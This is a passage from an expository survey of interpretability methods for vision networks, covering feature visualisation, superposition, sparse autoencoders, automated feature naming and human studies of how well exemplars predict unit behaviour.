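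In another test, they showed the images to six other classifiers. These recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a large convolutional network, but in only 20% to 64% of those made with Fourier coordinates. High agreement confirms that the images show the class, but it is weaker evidence that they show how this particular network recognises it, because other classifiers ought to do badly on a picture of a cue that only one network uses. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network, and that an informative one may need to look unnatural.

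In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose real reference images and look for a synthetic image that produces a similar spread of activations in each channel of several layers, instead of maximising activations. They compare two spreads by sorting both and matching values in order of size. Suppose a channel's activations are 5, 1 and 3 on the synthetic image and 2, 8 and 4 on a reference image. The targets for the synthetic image are then 8, 2 and 4, and the mean squared error is (9 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.7. They use the gradient of that error to adjust the image. A picture with fifty dog's eyes has a large error because it activates an eye channel in far more places than a real dog does.

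For a unit in the middle of the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target unit. Grass, for example, often appears with a bird's beak and activates its own channels, but the weighting should keep grass out of the synthesised image if the beak unit doesn't use it. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried, including theirs, still fails on complex spatial arrangements. Sorting may contribute to this, since it discards the positions of the activations.

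VITAL's pictures depend heavily on the reference images. For a class, Görgün and colleagues choose photographs of that class at random, and for an inner unit they use the real patches that activate it most. VITAL would therefore produce a picture of a dog's face for the invented "fur" unit of the previous section, whose top photographs were all close-ups of dogs. VITAL summarises the top exemplars more cleanly than a grid of nine photographs, but its pictures have the same bias.

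### Pictures from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) steers one with a text prompt. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence such as "a picture of a …", Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into an image, and the classifier scores the image. *DEXTER* then passes the gradient back through all three models to adjust a set of numbers placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words that the language model fills in. Optimising the prompt for one class takes about ten minutes.

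A comparison in the same paper indicates how much the generator contributes by itself. Carnemolla and colleagues made 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how often the images activated the class. The features under study belonged to the object in half the classes and were shortcuts in the rest. Shortcuts are cues that predict the label but are not part of what it names.

| Prompt | Object classes | Shortcut classes | Average |
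|---|---|---|---|
| The class name alone | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| DEXTER's optimised words | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

For the object classes, the search added only 1.5 points to what Stable Diffusion achieved from the class name alone, so a convincing picture of a tiger is poor evidence of what the classifier has learned about tigers. The search added 20 points for the shortcut classes, so the words chosen for those classes are informative about the classifier. Results varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 39 points. In a separate test, the researchers started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and it still recovered features of the right class.

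Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a prompt can only lead to images that words can describe, while many inner features are too fine-grained for that. They steer the diffusion model with the activation itself. Their reasoning begins with a general question: which collection of images should represent a feature? They want images that activate it strongly on average but otherwise differ from natural images as little as possible. To measure the difference they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), where p is the share of each kind of image in nature and q its share in the collection. The best collection has the form

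q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is the activation, β the strength of the preference for high activations, and Z the number that makes the shares add up to 1. It makes strongly activating images more common without excluding any.

The usual alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps only the images that produce an activation above a set level. A hypothetical feature with three levels of activation illustrates the difference.

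| Activation | Share of natural images | Share with threshold at 1 | Share with exp(β) = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Both collections have an average activation of 1.1, but the threshold collection diverges from natural images by 2.30 and the gradually weighted one by 1.51. Nine out of ten images above the threshold only just reach it, and raising it slightly would replace the whole collection with images at level 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that gradual weighting never diverges more than a threshold with the same average activation. They also find the predicted instability of thresholds in a simulation with two-dimensional data. Displaying the top-ranked photographs also applies a threshold, set at the activation of the last photograph shown. A drawback of their proposal in this example is that 29% of the images in the gradual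 collection lack the feature, so an unlucky viewer could see several irrelevant pictures.

A penalty implies an assumption about which images are probable. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). Without f(x), the penalty λR(x) = 0.5‖x‖² gives a distribution of pure noise, in which each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The single most probable image is uniform grey, but almost every image drawn from this distribution looks like television static. The image that maximises the objective may therefore be unlike typical images, even those typical of the distribution that the penalty implies.

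To sample images from the gradual collection, Zhou and colleagues had a diffusion model remove noise as usual. At each step, they estimated the finished image, computed the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate, and adjusted the image to increase the activation. They tested this on 100 random features that a sparse autoencoder variant had extracted from DINOv3, a large vision model, and tuned each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images shared a theme, without being told which method had made which images. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

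The study had only four human raters, and their agreement on a theme measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a feature responds to a wing-like curve, a diffusion model may well draw a whole bird around the curve, and all the raters may then write "bird". The equal activations confirm that each picture contains something that excites the feature, but they don't confirm that the theme people notice is what excites it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural-looking evidence that matters to the model.

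### Whether the network treats the picture like a photograph

A synthesised picture can drive a unit's activation far beyond its usual range without making sense, so we can't judge which pictures to trust by how high the activation is. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's image generator, one sparse-autoencoder feature reached 10.6, against a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. Its picture showed diagonal strokes, which matched the diagonal composition of its real exemplars. A raw channel of the same layer reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but its picture was a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers.

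Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a check based on the network's internal activations. If a synthesised image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the intermediate layers as well as at the end. They synthesised images for the classes of Inception-V1, a convolutional network, with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each layer, they measured the similarity of two images by the rank correlation between their activations. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. If those correlations were 0.50 and 0.30 in some layer, and the synthesised image's correlation with photographs of its class were 0.32, the image would score (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

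The scores were close to 0 for the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the low-scoring layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat needn't have the colours and textures of a photograph. But the low scores extend into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those for a photograph of one.

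Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The result is strong for the case they tested, but they tested only one network, one method and pictures of whole classes. The check also counts every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the class, so low similarity doesn't prove that the few units that matter behave differently. A high similarity score would be weaker evidence for VITAL, because it adjusts its images to reproduce the activations of photographs.

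### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. They scale images and activations to lie between 0 and 1. The investigator receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations, and must predict the activation f(x) for any new image x. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. They prove that, for most kinds of function, no rule for reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For every function f of such a kind, there is another of the same kind with identical visualisations on which the rule is off by at least half the range for some image.

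An image that maximises a unit's activation does not show how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose two units compute f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ for x between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.9, however, f gives 0.9 and g gives about 0.12, because f is proportional to its input while g is large only when x is close to 1. The visualisations give no basis for predicting different responses from the two units, and any single prediction for x = 0.9 is wrong by at least about 0.39 for one of them.

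The table gives the result for each kind of function. An answer of "no" means that nothing guarantees success.

| What the investigator knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or within a set error? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise error on its training data | No | No |
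| It never changes faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It is linear, possibly plus a constant, in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, possibly plus a constant, in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

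Two units can share the images that excite them most and least yet respond differently to other images, even if the units are linear and the images have only two pixels. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their minimum on the all-black image (0, 0) and their maximum on the all-white image (1, 1). For the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

The theorem shows that an image synthesised to maximise a unit's activation can't guarantee how the unit will respond to other images, but ordinary use seldom requires a guarantee. The theorem applies a worst-case standard, under which a method fails if there is even one function for which it badly predicts the response to a single image, however unlikely training is to produce that function. The table doesn't show how often a label based on a synthesised image would be right for typical photographs and typical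 trained units. Explanation by real photographs also fails by the worst-case standard, because nine examples and their activations don't determine the rest of a function.

The theorem also concerns the maximum and minimum without a penalty, which investigators mostly don't produce. With the penalty 0.5‖x‖², the two linear functions above give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and anyone who knew the functions were linear could read off the weights. A penalty that distorts the maximum can therefore make an image more informative. This doesn't solve the problem for deep networks, where the response near one peak reveals little about the response elsewhere, but it does mean that the table's results don't apply to every method of synthesis.

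A synthesised image proves that at least one pattern excites the unit, which anyone can verify by running the network on it. It can't prove that no other pattern does, so it is weak support for ruling out a behaviour, as in the claim "this unit ignores skin colour". People with access to a model can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead an auditor while its answers stay almost the same.

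Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence such as real examples. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, the synthesised image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The investigators then synthesised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the investigators revised their guess to the texture of fur. Real exemplars broadly agreed with this guess and provided most of the evidence for it. One was a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Because the extra term pushes the images to differ, it can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

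## Units with several meanings, and the search for cleaner features

Some units with varied exemplars have no common theme such as fur. In the Distill article *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit of Inception-V1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images synthesised for it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than anything all three share. No single label fits a polysemantic unit like this one, and an investigator can't tell from its activation whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

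### More features than units

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer's activations form a vector with one number per unit. A feature is a direction in that space, and it need not line up with any single unit. According to the hypothesis, the vector for an image is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

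where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is the strength with which it is present. There can be many more features than units, as long as most of the strengths are 0 on any one image.

For example, three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart: cat (0.87, 0.5), car (−0.87, 0.5) and dog (0, −1). We read a feature by taking the dot product of the units' activation vector with the feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so one feature at full strength changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. This change is called interference.

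| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Dog reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| dog | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, replacing the negative readings with 0 recovers it exactly. If two are present, each reads at half its strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. Suppose each feature occurs in 1% of images, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 3 images out of 10,000, so packing them together rarely causes errors. If each occurred in half of all images, two or more would occur together half the time.

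Unit 2 is polysemantic because a cat and a car each raise its activation to 0.5. Its top exemplars would be photographs that contain both, even though this network has no feature for cats in cars.

Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so thousands of features can share the layer with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up, and 38 unrelated features active at full strength would typically shift the reading of another by about 0.2.

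### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, investigators should look for the directions instead of labelling units, but they have only the activations to work from. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions from these activations and store them in its dictionary. The TopK version processes each activation vector x as follows.

1. Encode: subtract a learned constant b and multiply by a matrix, W_enc(x − b). This gives one number for each feature in the dictionary.
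2. Keep the K largest numbers and set the rest to 0. Call the result z.
3. Decode: multiply each remaining number by its feature's direction, add up the products and add b, which gives x̂ = W_dec z + b.
4. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and use its gradient to adjust both matrices and b.

Suppose the dictionary already contains the three directions above, with b = 0 and K = 1, and the vector is (0.80, 0.60). The readings are 0.99 for cat, −0.39 for car and −0.60 for dog. Only the cat reading is kept, and decoding it gives (0.86, 0.50), with a squared error of about 0.014. Nobody specifies the features in advance. With only K numbers for each vector, the error is lowest when the dictionary's directions match patterns that recur across many images.

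Colin and colleagues trained one such autoencoder for each of six vision transformers. They set K to 38 and made the dictionary ten times as large as the vector, so a vector of 768 numbers had 7,680 possible features, of which about 0.5% could be active at once. They trained on every patch of ImageNet's training images, or about 250 million vectors for a network with 196 patches per image. The dictionaries reproduced between 71% and 90% of the variance in the activations, so anyone who studies only the features will miss whatever the network does with the rest.

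For each feature, the investigator can display the photographs that activate it most and a map of where it fires in each. The autoencoder runs on every patch separately, so a feature's 196 activations on one image form a 14-by-14 map. Colin and colleagues instead made maps by covering random parts of the image and recording how the feature's activation changed. These displays are usually clearer for features than for units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters who didn't know which was which found features more interpretable than single units in every layer.

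### The features behind one decision

One photograph can activate hundreds of features, many of which may have little effect on the answer. We can find the ones that matter by splitting the class score into a contribution from each feature. If the score is a weighted sum w·x, replacing x with its reconstruction turns the score into a sum over features, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error. Feature j contributes zⱼ(w·dⱼ), its activation times the effect of its direction dⱼ on the class score. A feature with activation 6 and effect 0.1 contributes 0.6, while one with activation 4 and effect 0.5 contributes 2. So the most active feature isn't always the most important, just as the lettering channel wasn't in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car.

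Colin and colleagues ranked features by activation times gradient and picked the top three for each of 559 images. An investigator can then look at each feature's exemplars and at where the feature fired in the image.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the same connection using the network's own channels. It builds on a method that works backwards from the output to the pixels, dividing the class score among the units of each layer. At a chosen layer, concept relevance propagation keeps only the share that passes through one channel, then continues backwards from there. An ordinary heat map for "dog" might mark the whole head, while the map for one channel might mark only the eyes.

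The method also chooses exemplars differently, taking the images in which the channel contributed most to a class score instead of those in which it was most active. For the invented "fur" unit and the class "sheep", these would probably show fleeces, not dogs' faces. This helps with polysemantic channels too, since the exemplars of the cat-and-car unit for the class "sports car" should show cars, though the label "car" would then describe the unit only for that class.

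*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) searches for directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, but separately for each class. It cuts photographs of the class into crops and collects the activations of each crop, which a ReLU has made non-negative. It then approximates each crop's activations as a sum of a few shared patterns with non-negative weights. For example, the activations (2, 0, 4) and (1, 3, 2) can be written as 2 × (1, 0, 2) and 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 0). The crops with the largest weight for a pattern are its exemplars. To estimate a pattern's importance, CRAFT varies the weights and measures how much of the change in the class score is due to that pattern. It also traces the pattern's weight back to the pixels to draw a heat map. A handful of patterns per class is easier to review than 7,680 features, but a separate list for each class can't show which features several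 classes share.

### Giving features names

Few teams can label thousands of features by hand for every network they study. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used multimodal models, which accept both images and text, to write the labels. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on the image encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and compared three labeling procedures.

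The standard procedure gives the model the five images that most activate a feature and asks what they show. The researchers either hid the patches where the feature was inactive or laid a heat map over the images. In their new procedure, steering, they gave the model a blank white image, added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every position in one layer, and asked the model to describe the image. The answer then reflects the feature's effect on the rest of the model rather than what happens to accompany the feature in photographs. The third procedure steers the model while showing it the top images.

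Ferrando and colleagues scored the resulting names in several ways. They used a segmentation model to mark the region of an image that fitted the name, then computed its IoU with the region where the feature fired, much as Network Dissection does. They used CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, to compare the name with the active region. They also generated images from the name with a diffusion model and calculated how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did, which would be 50% by chance. The table shows the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

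| What the naming model receives | IoU | CLIP similarity | Drawn image beats random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image, feature switched on | 0.211 | 0.186 | 67.5% |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.190 | 72.3% |
| Top images with heat maps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 79.1% |
| Inactive patches hidden, feature switched on | 0.216 | 0.193 | 78.8% |
| Heat maps, feature switched on | 0.203 | 0.189 | 83.8% |

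The names contain information about the features, and combining both sources works best. Names from steering also improved when the researchers used larger language models. But an IoU of about 0.2 is low, since two regions of equal size would share only a third of their area. About 5,000 of 7,690 working features passed when the researchers chose the best of the three names for each feature and required an IoU of at least 0.2 and a moderate activation on drawn images.

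Names from top images can also describe something that often occurs alongside what the feature represents. One feature's top images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two procedures differed most in IoU. For InternVL3, 125 of these features were named as a background under steering but as an animal under top images with heat maps. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this number to 19. The share among all features is probably much lower, since these 300 were selected for their large disagreements.

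The drawn-image score may not penalise this mistake. A diffusion model that draws a bird perched on a branch will also draw the branch, so a feature for branches would respond and the wrong name would score well. This may partly explain why heat maps do better than hidden patches in the last column of the table but worse on IoU. Steering also has a weakness, because a blank image with one feature added everywhere is unlike anything in the model's training data.

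### Different dictionaries from the same network

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random start. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones). In a small model, 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were.

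Many of the features without a partner were still easy to interpret, so any single dictionary probably misses some interpretable features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises large activations instead of keeping the top K, was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

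Colin and colleagues repeated the test on images with a more lenient criterion, counting a feature as stable if any feature in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. The share of stable features ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Scores for how well people could predict where features fire, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.033 when the unstable features were left out. People's ability to interpret a feature is therefore little evidence that another training run would find it.

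Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial reply. Across many models, layers and types of autoencoder, they estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details.

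They also found that unstable features can reflect a structure that recurs. For example, suppose a network encodes the angle of an edge in a plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a direction in the other, yet both pairs span the same plane. The instability is therefore compatible with the claim that autoencoders find something real in the network, but it still counts against naming each direction as if it were a separate concept.

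### Interpretable features from random numbers

A more serious objection is that features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, and a model then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the accuracy scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models, the trained version scored higher. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the test doesn't give every feature a high score.

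The likely reason is that the input already has structure. A rare word produces a distinctive vector, and layers of random weights can pass that vector on without destroying it. But the features of random networks tended to be simpler, responding to one word or a few even in late layers, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular words with depth. La Rosa and colleagues' control with untrained image classifiers gave a similar result. So the content of the labels can distinguish a trained network from a random one even when the scores can't.

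In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also performed as well as the ordinary one in a test of causal editing, in which researchers change features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

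The result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, could learn freely. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

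Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true directions. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but the TopK type recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. So the 71% to 90% of variance that Colin and colleagues' dictionaries reproduced can't show that their features are the right ones.

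The evidence on images is thinner. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP by eye. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a stronger test. It keeps the activations of only the features most important to a class score, sets all others to their median values, and measures how much of the score remains. Averaged over different numbers of features kept, 94% remained in a transformer trained on labelled images, compared with 61% for single units and 30% for randomly chosen features. For CLIP, the figures were 82%, 32% and 27%. Features account for these networks' answers much better than units do. But the comparison didn't include a dictionary with random directions, and the causal editing results in language models suggest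 that one might also have done better than single units.

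## Whether people can predict a network from its exemplars

If exemplars explain a unit, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Researchers can check the prediction by running the network, so the test doesn't depend on whether the explanation looks sensible. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as the proportion of correct predictions people make with it minus the proportion they make without it. The subtraction matters because people can guess correctly for reasons unrelated to the exemplars.

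### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1, nine that activated it least, and two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. Participants had to pick the new photograph that strongly activated the channel. Ten people were right in 92% of cases with real exemplars and in 82% with images synthesised by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Without exemplars, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance.

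If participants know the answer in a proportion k of cases and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, an accuracy of 92% means that they knew the answer in 84% of cases, and an accuracy of 82% means that they knew it in 64%.

In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating photograph, they were right 73% of the time, compared with about 65% for a single synthesised image. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between randomly chosen channels and ones picked for their clear visualisations.

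Real exemplars had an advantage in this test because the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but the task can't test whether synthesised images separate what causes a response from what only occurs alongside it. Someone who mistakes a feather unit for a bird unit will still correctly choose the photograph of a bird.

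### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Knowing that the unit responds to "birds" helps little in deciding whether the head or the wing matters more.

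Four groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw a different kind of exemplar, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. Accuracy was 67% to 68% with synthesised images and 66% to 67% with real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. It was 60% with no exemplars. The differences among the four kinds of exemplar were not significant.

Exemplars therefore had a utility of only about 7 percentage points. Some simple rules that need no exemplars were almost as accurate. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform patch. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

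The task is an imperfect test of causal understanding. A square of that size covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 photograph, so it often hides a cause along with its surroundings. Some pairs of squares also had similar effects, and people tended to be more accurate when the effects differed more. But these difficulties applied to every group, and they don't explain why the images that supposedly isolate causes gave no advantage over ordinary photographs.

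### More networks and harder photographs

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 participants per unit. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images.

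With real exemplars, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 points would have little practical relevance. Synthesised images were less helpful than real ones for every network tested with both. The researchers left vision transformers out of that comparison because they had no satisfactory way to synthesise images for them.

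They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants saw the same exemplars as before, but the new photographs no longer came from the very ends of the range. Those at the upper end came from the 99th percentile, so they still excited the unit more than 99% of images did. Accuracy fell sharply with real exemplars and nearly to chance with synthesised ones. The units that people found easiest in the first version were not reliably the ones on which they stayed accurate in the second.

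This limitation is more serious than any difference between networks. It fits the earlier evidence that a unit's top images are a poor guide to the rest of its range. An accuracy of 80% or 92% measures how well people recognise a unit's extreme inputs, and it drops once the inputs are strong but not extreme.

### Replacing the participants

Testing all of Inception-V1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the task with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers had tuned to match people's judgements. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating exemplars, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q a new photograph. The method computes

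Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to E⁺) − (average similarity of q to E⁻).

If q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit and q⁻ the one that doesn't, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The constant α sets how strongly the probability depends on differences in similarity. The researchers chose it using 5% of the units that people had already rated. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

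In an invented example, q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.20 and Δ(q⁻) = −0.05. With α = 6, p = σ(6 × 0.25) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

The scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for single units, near the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the scores to predict accuracy on untested units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these in each of two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random units, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

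They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception-V1 had the highest. These averages correlated at about −0.5 with accuracy on ImageNet, so more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. Much of the difference between networks came from the number of units with scores near chance.

The method measures whether a unit's strongest images resemble each other more than they resemble its weakest ones, not what the unit computes. Its results closely match people's, which suggests that people may do something similar. The test is lenient enough that the unit for cats' faces and car fronts could pass it, since a new photograph of a cat would resemble some of the exemplars. This leniency may be one reason why an exploratory comparison found no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoders. Even an untrained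 network scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures separately how clearly a feature's exemplars share a theme and whether they have several distinct meanings. This should help with units like the cat-and-car one.

### Right answers by elimination

People can also succeed at the two-photograph task without knowing what excites a unit. If all the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, they can infer that the other is the answer. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating images had played an important role in their decisions.

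Colin and colleagues measured the effect with a control experiment. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. If the task measured only knowledge of what excites the unit, accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for a convolutional network, ResNet-50 (2,480 trials), and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

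In the comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, which leaves 23 points and about 26 points, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But a network with a higher baseline has less room to gain. ResNet-50 achieved 57.5% of its possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 achieved 56.9% of its possible 46.4, which is practically a tie. The control is good evidence that raw scores can't rank these two networks, but weaker evidence that the transformer is easier to understand.

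Whether elimination is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Someone who knows what a unit doesn't respond to can make some correct predictions about it without knowing what it represents, which is what researchers usually want to learn from exemplars. Elimination can't explain all of the earlier successes. Borowski and colleagues' participants reached 73% with one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones, and the task with covered squares didn't use weakly activating images either. The automated score does use weakly activating images, so the ranking of 835 networks may contain the same distortion.

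### Clicking and describing

In May 2026 Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Two of the six vision transformers they studied, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large general collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The researchers tested sparse-autoencoder features from each model's last layer instead of single units. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

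In the first task, participants studied a feature's exemplars and clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to fire. The researchers compared the click with the feature's heat map for that photograph, made by a random-covering method called RISE. Let p be the proportion of the map's pixels with values no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and m the same proportion for the map's mean value. The localizability score is

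s = 0.5p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

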